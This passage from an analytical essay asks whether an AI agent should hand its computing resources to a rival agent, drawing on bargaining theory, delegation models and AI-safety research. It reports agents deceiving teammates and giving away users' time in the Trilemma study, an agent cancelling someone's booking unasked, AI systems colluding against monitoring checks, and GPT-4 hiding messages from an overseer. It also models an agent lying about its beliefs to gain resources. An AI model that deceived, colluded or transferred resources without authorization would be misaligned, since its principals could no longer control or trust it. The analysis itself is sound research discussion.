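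It can also be hard to tell in advance which project is stronger. The United States initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. If the government had given everything to the favourite, its choice would have depended on when it decided.

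But the same government paid for all five methods. Those who favour yielding can say that the rival should take the holder's machines and run two projects itself. If each has an independent 0.6 chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, compared with 0.8 for two separate owners. The holder should keep its machines only if its own project is more likely than the rival's second to succeed when the rival's first fails. If the rival tends to repeat its mistakes, so that its second project would succeed in only 40% of those cases, its overall chance is 0.76 and two separate owners do better.

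Evidence from language models suggests that separate owners may repeat each other's mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, which is a reason to keep a second project under a different owner. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If the holder's project would fail in 80% of the cases where the rival's does, instead of 50%, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.68, and a single enlarged project would have a much lower probability to exceed.

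A second attempt also helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet the majority's answer was right only 84.3% of the time, because the models often made the same mistakes. The holder's separate attempt is therefore most useful on problems where success is easy to recognise, such as finding a proof that a computer can check.

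### The value of waiting

An agent that keeps its machines today can still give them away next month, but once it gives them away, it cannot count on getting them back. Economists have studied the same asymmetry in decisions about land. A government that preserves a forest can still clear it after learning what it is worth, but clearing it now cannot be undone. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term in its title as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

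Suppose the holder would produce 100 cures with its machines, a rival that shares its goals would produce 150, and a rival with other goals would produce none. If the holder is 80% sure that the rival shares its goals, yielding now has an expected value of 0.8 × 150 = 120 cures. But if it will know for certain in a month, it can wait, then yield if the goals match and keep its machines if they don't. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140 cures. So the holder may do better to wait even when its confidence is well above 2/3, the threshold at which yielding beats keeping the machines for good.

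The 20 extra cures come from choosing after the facts are known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the gain as the expected value of the best choice made with the information, minus the value of the best choice made without it. Ignoring losses from delay, the gain can't be negative, because a holder that learns more can still make the choice it would have made anyway. But Fisher stresses that waiting has value only if the decision-maker expects to learn something and can still act on it. The second condition fails if the rival could seize the machines next month.

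The argument for waiting is weaker if the rival hides its goals. If a month of observation would expose only half of the rivals with other goals, the expected value of waiting falls to 130 cures. If it would expose none, the agent gains nothing by waiting. A promise to return the machines on request might remove the need to wait, but only if the rival would still honor the promise once it had the machines.

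Supporters of yielding will point to the losses from delay. If perfect information arrives at the end of the month, those losses depend on what the machines do in the meantime. If they stand idle and their hours are lost, waiting is worthwhile only if it wastes no more than about 14 of the 100 units. If the holder keeps using the machines, each unit still produces one cure, and the holder can use up to 50 units before it would have done better to yield at once.

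Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing a decision may avoid spending on unnecessary measures but allows more warming if the threat is real. In medicine, patients may die before a later cure reaches them. The holder also has less to learn as it becomes more confident. At 95% confidence, perfect information would add only 5 cures, and a holder that kept its machines running should wait no longer than it takes to use about 10 units.

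## The case for merging or a conditional handover

Waiting lets the holder choose after it has learned more. The two agents can also agree in advance what to do in each case. For example, they might agree that the rival gets all the machines if its current project succeeds and that the holder gets them all if it fails. The agreement can be a conditional handover or a merger. Supporters of this position think outright handover is wasteful because it ignores the chance that the holder is right to doubt the rival, and that outright refusal is wasteful because it leaves the machines with whoever happened to own them.

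### Trading and merging

The case for merging goes back to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), which begins with two companies that want to cooperate. Trading requires them to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with hidden information. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, such as the cost of monitoring staff.

Dai thought two AI systems could merge without the agency costs that merged companies face. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed objective, whereas a merged company has to supervise its staff continually. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

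Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined objective, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noticed that this process could stop with two large groups, because no third party would be left to check them.

A holder that merges gives up as much control as one that hands everything over, since it cannot take its machines back from the new AI. In return, it gets a say in what the new AI will do with both its own machines and the rival's.

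Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Robin Hanson had suggested that people try to keep today's laws in place as AIs become far more capable, because AIs that used those laws to keep the peace among themselves might respect human property too. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. He also pointed out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't. He worried that such an AI would be less competitive, though its owners could also see this as a reason to forbid mergers.

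One commenter objected that AIs may not have explicit utility functions. A powerful AI might behave as if it were maximising something, but its neural network might encode its preferences in a form that nobody could easily write down. Dai replied that AIs could merge without writing their preferences down. They could isolate the part of each network that encodes its preferences, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If some AIs could not isolate their preferences, he expected that others of nearly equal intelligence could, and that these would outcompete the rest because they could merge.

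That reply assumes someone can build AIs of the second kind without giving up much capability. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) argues that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so planning to merge those functions is not much better than planning to merge the utility functions of two people.

The objection is weaker against a conditional handover. Two laboratories can agree that one of them will get the machines if its project succeeds, without either knowing how the other represents its goals. They only need to be able to tell whether the project has succeeded.

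### Combining two sets of preferences

A weighted sum of two utility functions is found by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Because the two agents from earlier feel differently about risk, a handover is worth 0.88 to the holder and 1.2 to the rival, while keeping the machines is worth 1 to both.

With equal weights, the handover scores 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.04, so a merged agent would go ahead. If the holder's weight is two-thirds, the score drops to about 0.99 and the merged agent would leave the machines where they are. The decision changes when the holder's weight passes 62.5%.

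These weights are meaningful only because both agents use the same scale, on which 100 cures are worth 1 and no cures are worth 0. If the holder multiplied all its utilities by ten, its own decisions would stay the same, but a merged agent with equal weights would now keep the machines, as the holder prefers. Agents that negotiate over weights therefore have to negotiate over scales too.

A policy specifies what to do after every possible observation. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one agent without being worse for another. Two agents that settle on a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal miss an improvement that neither would oppose. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the agents have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. *Servant of Many Masters*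 (2017), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, summarises his theorem.

### When the agents disagree about who is more capable

Two agents considering a handover may well disagree about how much the rival would achieve, which is the fact that matters most. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover that case, but Critch extended it in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He found that a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each agent's utility using that agent's own beliefs, and must shift control over time towards the agent whose beliefs predicted events better. After each observation, the policy multiplies the weight on each agent's utility by the probability that agent had assigned to the observation.

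Suppose the holder and the rival each start with a weight of 0.5, and the rival is about to finish a project. The holder gives the project a 20% chance of success and the rival gives it 60%. If it succeeds, the holder's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the rival's becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, a ratio of 3 to 1 in the rival's favour. If it fails, the holder's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the rival's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, a ratio of 2 to 1 in the holder's favour.

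Suppose each agent has 100 units of computing power to use once the result is known. Both agree that the holder would get 1 cure from each unit. The rival believes it would get 1.5, but the holder thinks the rival would get only 0.6. After a success, the weighted estimate of the rival's yield is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.275 cures per unit, so a merged agent would give the rival all 200 units. After a failure, the estimate is 0.9, so the holder would get all 200.

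The table shows how many cures each agent expects, by its own beliefs, from this policy and three simpler ones.

| Policy | Holder expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own machines | 160 | 250 |
| Holder hands everything over | 120 | 300 |
| Rival hands everything over | 200 | 200 |
| Machines go to the rival after success, to the holder after failure | 184 | 260 |

Both agents expect more cures from the last policy than from using their own machines. The holder assigns a 20% chance to 120 cures and an 80% chance to 200, which averages 184. The rival assigns a 60% chance to 300 and a 40% chance to 200, which averages 260. The holder estimates that refusing to cooperate would lose 24 cures.

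The holder accepts this deal because the rival is also committing machines. If the rival had none, the holder would expect 92 cures from the same arrangement and 100 from keeping its own machines, so it would refuse. The example also assumes that the holder would still expect the rival to get only 0.6 cures per unit after the project succeeded. A holder that raised its estimate above 1 after a success would want to hand over its machines anyway, so it could wait for the result without a deal.

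Critch and Russell prove the theorem by imagining a coin flipped before anything else happens. The coin picks one party, whose beliefs about the world are then true and whose utility is the one that counts. The starting weights are the coin's probabilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be best for a single agent that cannot see how the coin landed. Such an agent would treat every observation as evidence about the coin and update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is why the weights change.

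If the two agents share a goal, the coin determines only whose beliefs are true, so the shift in weights is ordinary learning. If their goals differ, the better predictor also gets more of what it wants, which Critch compares to settling a bet.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed weights can give both of them 27. If Alice's weight is more than two-thirds, the robot always gives her the whole cake, and if it is less than one-third, Bob always gets it. In between, the robot cuts the cake in half.

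Critch's rule corrects a detail in Dai's proposal. In a note for specialists, Dai described the merged AI as averaging the two agents' beliefs and, separately, their utilities. That works if the agents share a goal, because it gives the same answer as Critch's rule. For Alice and Bob, averaging gives even odds on the cake's colour, so a robot that weights their utilities equally splits the cake, and each gets a utility of 20.

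Two later papers show that fixed weights require strong conditions when people's beliefs are imprecise, meaning that each person considers a range of probabilities plausible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that a planner must ignore somebody if there is no probability that everyone ranks among the most plausible, and that even slight differences can force the planner to follow a single person's preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second condition about when society should respect agreement, and finds that society can then give weight to everyone's preferences only if they all hold the same precise beliefs.

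In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested the changing weights in a small simulation. An agent crosses a frozen lake, laid out as a grid, on behalf of two parties who want it to reach different goals. The first party believes every move will go as intended, while the second believes a fifth of moves will slip in the wrong direction.

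On a lake where nothing slipped, the agent first headed towards the second party's goal, then turned towards the first party's after eight moves had worked. The first party had given each move a probability of 1 of working and the second had given it 0.8, so the eight successes raised the first party's relative weight about sixfold. On a slippery lake, the first move went wrong, and the first party's weight fell to zero because it had considered this impossible. Under the theorem, a weight of zero can never recover, so an agent entering such an agreement should avoid claiming to be certain.

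Desai and colleagues also tracked how much reward the losing party still expected. On the lake without slips, the second party's estimate began to fall sharply when the agent turned away from that party's goal. They warned that such a party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Sharing a goal does not remove the temptation. If the rival's project succeeds, the stubborn holder in the computing example expects 120 cures from the agreed transfer, but 160 if it backs out and keeps its own machines. The agreement therefore needs to bind both sides or move the machines in stages.

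### Agreements that depend on disagreement

Alice and Bob both like their bet only because at least one of them is wrong. Economists have asked whether such unanimity is a good reason to do anything. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in which each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but that is hardly a compelling reason for society to want the duel.

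In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test for such cases. A deal passes if everyone prefers it and there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer it. They describe a computer scientist who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor puts the chance at only 30% but is willing to invest $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. That deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on either figure. The cake bet fails because Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third.

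Agents that share a goal always pass this test. Suppose each expects more cures from a plan than from the present arrangement. If both instead held the average of their beliefs, they would expect the average of their two original gains, which is also positive. In the computing example, with the average belief, they would expect 222 cures from the conditional policy and 205 if each agent uses its own machines. The objection to betting therefore applies to a merger only to the extent that the agents want different things.

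Averaging beliefs can also go wrong when each agent knows something the other doesn't. Mongin and Pivato (2019) raise this as the complementary ignorance objection in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. Suppose exactly one of three drugs works. The holder's tests have ruled out the first, the rival's have ruled out the third, and each agent thinks its two remaining drugs are equally likely to work. Averaging their beliefs gives the second drug a probability of 50%, but their combined evidence shows that it works.

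Critch's theorem assumes that each agent knows what the other believes and has already revised its own beliefs in response. When that isn't true, he suggests that one agent might accept a smaller weight in exchange for the other's information. Agents that share a goal usually have no reason to ask for anything in return for information, so they should compare their evidence first, then use changing weights for whatever disagreement remains.

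### Choosing among the possible divisions

The theorem specifies how the weights should change but not what they should be at the start. If the rival has all the weight from the start, the result is an outright handover, which is also Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that two nations would hardly agree to a policy that served only one of them.

In the computing example, any starting weight for the rival between about 21% and 62% leads to the same policy, in which who gets the machines depends on whether the project succeeds. Below that range the rival hands everything over at once, and above it the holder does. The agents can also bargain over variations on this policy. The rival might demand 75 of the 200 units even if its project fails, in which case the holder would expect 160 cures and the rival 275. Or the holder might demand 33 units even if the project succeeds, in which case it would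 expect about 187 cures and the rival about 250. Both deals, and all the deals between them, are Pareto-optimal, and each agent would do at least as well as with its own machines. The theorem gives no reason to choose one of these deals over another.

Each agent can also lie to improve its position. Critch notes that a party may exaggerate what it could get without an agreement, so that the other side offers more, or may misreport its beliefs to make the stakes seem higher. Suppose the holder in the example falsely claims to believe that the rival would prevent 0.6 cures with every unit. Even after a success, the weighted estimate of the rival's yield is now −0.6 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.75 = 0.975, so the holder gets all 200 units whatever happens. By the holder's true beliefs, this raises the expected total from 184 cures to 200. A holder that cares only about cures may therefore have a motive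 to lie, because it thinks the lie will lead to more of them.

One NIPS referee for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) was more optimistic, because each party benefits from supplying a model that predicts events well. That incentive discourages lies about whether the project will succeed, since everyone will see the result, but not lies about what the rival would do with machines it never receives. Another referee doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the scheme to work, and thought they would often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favoured the other side.

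If the agents cannot agree on a division, they may lose all the gains from cooperating. Critch and Russell worry that if two nations cannot agree on a policy for a shared AI, each will build its own, and the resulting race will leave both less time to make their systems safe. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each system were aligned, meaning it pursued the goals its makers intended.

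The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, gave a reason for compromise in its summary of his result. It argued that for a group developing superintelligent AI, whether the system has that group's values or another group's matters much less than whether it is misaligned. Groups that believe this should care more about reaching a safe agreement than about their exact share. But they also have to agree on how hard alignment is, and MIRI observed that developers' beliefs about this vary widely.

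The problem of choosing a division is certain to disappear only if the agents share both goals and beliefs. Each policy then has the same expected value, *V*, for both agents, so the weighted sum is *wV* + (1 − *w*)*V* = *V* whatever the holder's weight, *w*. Sharing only one of the two is not enough. The two agents with different attitudes to risk agreed on every probability but still needed to know whether the holder's weight was above 62.5%, and the agents in the computing example shared goals but still had to choose a division. If the holder in the computing example became convinced that the rival would get 1.5 cures from each unit, both agents would expect 300 cures from giving the rival everything and would have nothing left to negotiate.

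## The case for leaving the decision to the agents' principals

Two agents may agree completely about a handover and still have no right to make it. A program that runs a hospital's machines is like an employee with access to the company's bank account. The employee may be right that another company would spend the money better, but still can't give it away. On this view, the program should tell the hospital what it knows about the rival and let the hospital decide.

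### What the principal wants

Suppose the hospital told the holder to cure as many patients as possible, meaning its own patients, and a second hospital gave the rival the same instruction. Both agents took the words literally, so they share the goal of curing as many patients as possible anywhere. If the holder keeps its 100 units of computing power, 100 of the first hospital's patients recover. If it hands them over, 150 patients recover, but only 60 of them are the first hospital's. Both agents therefore favour the handover, even though 40 fewer of the first hospital's patients would recover.

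An impartial observer might favour the handover too, and the hospital might agree if the holder made the case well. That is a reason to ask the hospital, since it would make the sacrifice.

Supporters of yielding can answer that the instructions are at fault, since a holder with exactly its principal's goals would refuse this handover and make any that the hospital would want. But the holder has to guess those goals. Suppose it is 80% sure that the hospital cares equally about everyone's patients. By the hospital's standards, handing over the machines without asking is worth 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 60 = 132 cures on average. Asking first is worth 140, because the hospital can refuse if the holder has guessed wrong. Waiting to learn the rival's goals was worth the same in the earlier example.

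Agents sometimes guess wrong about what their principals want. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Without being asked to, the agent cancelled another member's booking, and it could not undo the cancellation.

### Who answers for the result

A handover can also make it hard to tell who is responsible for harm. Suppose the rival uses the first hospital's machines to design a drug that injures people. The first hospital knew nothing about the drug, the second hospital never asked for the machines, and neither program can pay damages.

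Hammond and colleagues point out that legal liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent intended or should have expected the harm it caused, perhaps nobody is liable. When they wrote in 2025, courts had decided few cases about what people should expect from such agents. If the law can settle who is responsible for each agent, joint and several liability might help with harms that several agents cause together. Under that doctrine, a victim can recover the full amount from any one responsible party.

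Tomašev and colleagues want every transfer of authority to come with accountability. In their framework, if agent A gives a task to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it, even if C is at fault. Since A may be unable to watch C directly, B monitors C and sends A a signed report, which might record that C finished its part using five hours of processor time. A trusted outsider certifies that B is competent to monitor.

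Even so, a long chain of delegation may leave the human at the top with little idea of what is happening at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. An agent about to give away everything it controls could hardly cover that liability, so it would have to stop and ask.

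The framework's rules on permissions nearly rule out a handover. An agent that delegates a task may grant only the access the task requires, such as permission to read certain records but not change them. An outside verifier may also have to approve the transfer, because an agent can be good at its own job and still judge other agents poorly. If the recipient's reputation drops suddenly or it behaves suspiciously, it immediately loses its access, as does any agent it passed that access to. Under these rules, an agent holding machines could lend them for a particular job but could not permanently give them all away. The framework is a proposal, though, and much of it depends on certificates, reputation records and monitoring standards that many agents would have to adopt.

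### When a handover is collusion

Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, as when companies agree to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues apply the term to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including systems with the same interests. Two agents can therefore collude even if neither wants anything for itself.

The best evidence comes from markets, where the agents' interests only partly coincide. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across all areas with any competition. The results suggest that the algorithms learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense, although their developers may not have intended this.

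A bank might use one AI system to trade and another to check the trades. Both systems share the goal of making money for the bank. They calculate that the trader would earn more with the checker's computing time than the checker would save by finding mistakes, so the checker hands that time over. If the calculation is wrong, the bank no longer has a system that would notice the error. Hammond and colleagues warn that many promising methods for making advanced AI safe depend on one system checking or opposing another, and that collusion would undermine them. These methods tend to assume that the systems have different objectives, which isn't true of a holder and rival with shared goals.

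The same behaviour is harmless when the principal has arranged it. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own virtual machines and identical instructions to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. It wanted the agents to cooperate, and they could all coordinate on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new.

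Some researchers think designers can prevent collusion without asking principals to approve each transfer. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that collusion is easy to avoid among AI systems that only answer questions, however intelligent they are. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument, he asked what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested AI. According to Hammond and colleagues, his later proposals would restrict the systems' communication, architectures, training data and objectives. They add that very few studies have tested how well safety methods withstand collusion.

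Using more systems can also help, because one honest system may be enough to expose a plot. If each system independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two systems and about 12% for 20. But 20 copies of the same model are not independent, since whatever persuades one to keep quiet will probably persuade the rest. Critics of Drexler also argue that if systems far more intelligent than their designers would all gain by cooperating, the designers should not expect to foresee every way they might do so.

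A handover is a difficult case for Drexler's approach because it may involve only two agents, which share an objective and need to communicate to arrange the transfer. Monitoring their messages may not be enough either. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which, in 26% of attempts, GPT-4, a model from 2023, hid messages in ordinary text without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18% for the weaker GPT-3.5. Requiring the principals' approval removes the need to interpret the agents' messages, provided that the machines cannot change hands without that approval.

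### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude's principals are the parties whose instructions it should give weight to, currently Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the people who use those products.

Whether another AI agent counts as a principal depends on its role. In one example in the document, Claude negotiates for one person against an agent that represents someone else and may be a copy of Claude. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but it should not represent the other side's interests and does not have to follow the other agent's instructions. When one copy of Claude directs several others, it acts as their principal, and anything they send back counts as information, even if it is worded as an instruction.

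Under these rules, how an agent should respond to a handover request depends on who is asking, even if the agents have identical goals. If a directing copy tells one of its subagents to release some machines, the subagent should normally do so. If the subagent asks for the directing copy's machines, the directing copy should treat the request as a suggestion. A copy of Claude working for one hospital has no duty to obey a copy working for another, however capable the other is. It can recommend the handover to its own hospital, and if the hospital reasonably refuses, it may voice its disagreement but should respect the decision. Anthropic expects to write more detailed guidance for settings where many agents work together.

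### Two agents avoiding the same colleague

*Trilemma* shows what can happen when agents put their own users first. Taraz and colleagues simulated a company in which four employees let their AI agents divide up the work for a two-week project. Alice and Carol are data scientists, Bob is an engineer and Dan is a product manager. One task needs a data scientist and an engineer, and the other a data scientist and a product manager, so either Alice or Carol has to work with Bob.

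Both women privately refuse to because he has repeatedly harassed colleagues and made sexist comments. Their agents learn this from private messages and have been told to keep such things confidential. Dan's agent keeps asking what the real obstacle is. The agents have half an hour to settle the matter, and their users have told them not to wait for approval.

Alice and Carol share a preference only in the sense that Charles and Francis did. Each wants "I do not work with Bob", but "I" refers to a different person in each case, so their goals conflict.

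The main experiment ran ten times with each of seven models whose weights are publicly available. Of the 140 agents representing Alice or Carol, 135 tried to keep their user away from Bob. Of those 135, 41 made false claims, for example that their user was especially well prepared for Dan's task, and another 66 misled the others by presenting a true but secondary reason as the real one. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. None of the 20 runs with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did.

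In a separate set of runs, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they would not work with Bob. Taraz and colleagues examined 105 runs in which Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol. In 74, they found at least one cooperative gesture, such as declining to push Carol towards Bob's task. In 26, the agent pushed her towards the task and made no such gesture. The other five were mixed or neutral.

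Some of the agents that pushed knew that the other user shared their own user's preference. The researchers read the reasoning behind five randomly chosen pushing messages, and in three of them the agent mentioned the shared preference immediately before deciding to push. One of Alice's agents reasoned that neither woman should be forced to work with Bob, decided that Carol would merely be left without a task, and asked her to give up her claim. In another case, Alice's agent called it unfortunate that Carol would end up with Bob, then told the team that the split was simply "arithmetic". Some agents treated protecting their own user as their only duty.

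Loyalty also did not stop agents from giving away their users' time. In the main experiment, 31 of the 180 agents across all nine models offered the other data scientist a favour, such as reviewing her work, although the employee who would have to do it had never agreed. The favours were small and almost never changed the outcome, but they are the part of the experiment closest to an unauthorised handover.

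The deadlocks are weaker evidence against leaving decisions to principals than they may seem, because the researchers told the agents not to pass the decision to anyone else and told the manager's agent not to reassign the tasks. Asking Alice and Carol separately would not have helped much, since each would have refused to work with Bob, but someone with authority over both of them could have changed the project. In one run, Alice's agent guessed that Carol might be avoiding Bob too, stopped pressing her, and privately offered to take the question to the manager together. Two hospitals have no manager in common, so they have to bargain if they disagree about a handover.

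### The cost of asking

The main objection to this position is that principals are slow. The holder gained 8 cures on average by asking the hospital, assuming an immediate answer. If the holder keeps using its machines while it waits, asking is better only if the answer comes before it has used 20 of its 100 units. If the machines stand idle and their hours are lost, the limit is about 6 units.

Small transfers make the problem worse. Suppose the agents find 200 chances a day to move one unit of computing power, and each move would gain half a cure. Both hospitals would want all 100 extra cures, but no administrator could review 200 requests a day carefully. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without properly checking them. The hospital would then be running an approval system that gave it little protection.

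Principals can avoid much of this by agreeing on standing permissions in advance. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, Tomašev and colleagues would let agents act without a new request if they meet set conditions, such as belonging to a certain organisation or having a good enough reputation. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only when an agent needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. For example, the two hospitals could let either agent lend the other up to 20 units a day, as long as both hospitals can see the record and either hospital can end the arrangement.

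The principals would have to decide how much freedom to give their agents. The economist Wouter Dessein's model of delegation shows that a principal can gain by leaving a decision to a better-informed agent whose goals differ slightly from its own. The principals would also have to consider whether a much more capable borrower would keep its promise to return the machines.

Competition could weaken these limits. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents competing on speed and price will be tempted to skip expensive checks, so they want some checks to be compulsory for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. There is a strong case for also requiring a check before a permanent transfer of all the holder's machines. Such a transfer happens at most once, so asking about it won't overwhelm anyone, and if the agent has misjudged what the hospital wanted, the hospital cannot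 undo the transfer afterwards.

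## How much difference in goals a handover can tolerate

Two hospitals that let their agents lend each other machines don't need the agents to have identical goals, and can't expect them to. An agent can benefit from handing its resources to a rival that knows more, even if their goals differ slightly, as long as the rival's choices would come closer to what the agent wants than the agent's own choices would.

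### Leaving one decision to the rival

The clearest results concern single decisions. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with asking that agent for information before making it oneself. Delegating is better as long as the conflict between the two parties' goals is not too large relative to the delegating party's uncertainty.

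Suppose the holder has to choose the dose of a new drug. By the holder's standards, the best dose lies somewhere between 0 and 1 gram, and every value is equally likely. The loss from a wrong dose is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04. The rival knows the best dose exactly, but it cares a little more about a fast cure and a little less about side effects, so it always prefers a dose higher by *b*, which economists call its bias.

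A holder that decides alone will choose 0.5, the middle of the range. Its error can be as large as 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the rival decides, the error is always *b*, so the loss is *b*². The rival is the better choice when *b*² is less than 1/12, so *b* must be below about 0.289. The holder should therefore accept even a rival that overshoots by slightly more than a quarter of the range. At *b* = 0.1, the loss is 0.01, about an eighth of what the holder would lose alone.

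The tolerance shrinks as the holder learns more. If its own tests have already narrowed the best dose to between 0.4 and 0.6, it loses 0.0033 on average by choosing 0.5. It should then no longer leave the decision to a rival with a bias of 0.1. For a range of width *w*, the largest bias it should tolerate is 0.289*w*.

In this model, the rival can never miss the holder's target by more than its bias, so a holder that fears a rival with entirely different goals still needs the probability thresholds from the case for keeping resources.

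### Why advice is worse

If the holder keeps the decision and asks the rival for what it knows, it can't trust any exact figure the rival reports. If the holder believed every report, the rival would add 0.1 to the true figure. If the holder knew this and subtracted 0.1, the rival would add 0.2, and so on.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

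With a bias of 0.1, the rival can convey at most whether the best dose is below or above 0.3. The holder then chooses the middle of the interval, either 0.15 or 0.65. The rival has no reason to lie. If the best dose is 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two doses, so it prefers 0.15 when the best dose is lower and 0.65 when it is higher. A dividing line at 0.5 would tell the holder more, but the rival would lie about some doses below it. If the best dose were 0.45, the rival would want 0.55. The middles of the new intervals are 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.55 is closer to 0.75, so the rival would report "high".

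The average loss from this advice is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, three times the loss of *b*² from letting the rival decide. Smaller biases allow more intervals, but in this example the loss from advice is always greater than *b*². Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice conveys no information.

Longer conversations barely help. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that neither many rounds of talks nor a neutral mediator whose recommendations the holder may ignore can bring the loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.03 at a bias of 0.1. A small difference in goals harms advice more than it harms delegation, although advice looked like the mildest and safest form of deference when the two agents had identical goals. The proof assumes that the holder can't check what the rival tells it. If the rival had to show its test results, it would have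 much less room to exaggerate.

### Why a veto can backfire

A holder could also let the rival propose a dose and keep the right to reject it. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the holder's payoff unless the conflict is extreme.

Suppose the patient gets 0.5 grams if the holder rejects the rival's proposal. If the best dose is 0.45, the rival would like to propose 0.55. The holder can work out the best dose from that proposal, and it vetoes the proposal because 0.5 is closer to 0.45 than 0.55 is. The holder vetoes every honest proposal between 0.5 and 0.7 for the same reason. To get a higher dose accepted, the rival has to propose one that the holder would associate with a much higher best dose.

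In one equilibrium, the rival proposes 0.9 grams whenever the best dose is between 0.6 and 0.8. The holder accepts because 0.5 would be just as far from the best dose on average. A patient who needs 0.6 grams may get 0.9. The average loss is about 0.015, compared with 0.01 if the holder had no veto.

This result assumes that the holder cannot choose the default, meaning the action taken after a veto. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's condition: with a default of *d*, full delegation is better than a veto whenever the bias *b* is at most (1 − *d*)/3, or about 0.167 for a default of 0.5. But Mylovanov showed that a holder who can choose the default can reverse the result by setting it at 1 − *b*, which is 0.9 for a bias of 0.1. The rival then proposes whatever it likes up to 0.9, and the holder accepts because no such proposal is further from the truth than the default.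 The effect is the same as letting the rival choose freely below a cap.

| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Holder decides alone | 0.083 |
| Rival advises, holder decides | 0.031 |
| Rival proposes, holder can veto, default 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Rival decides | 0.010 |
| Rival decides, up to a cap of 0.9 | 0.009 |

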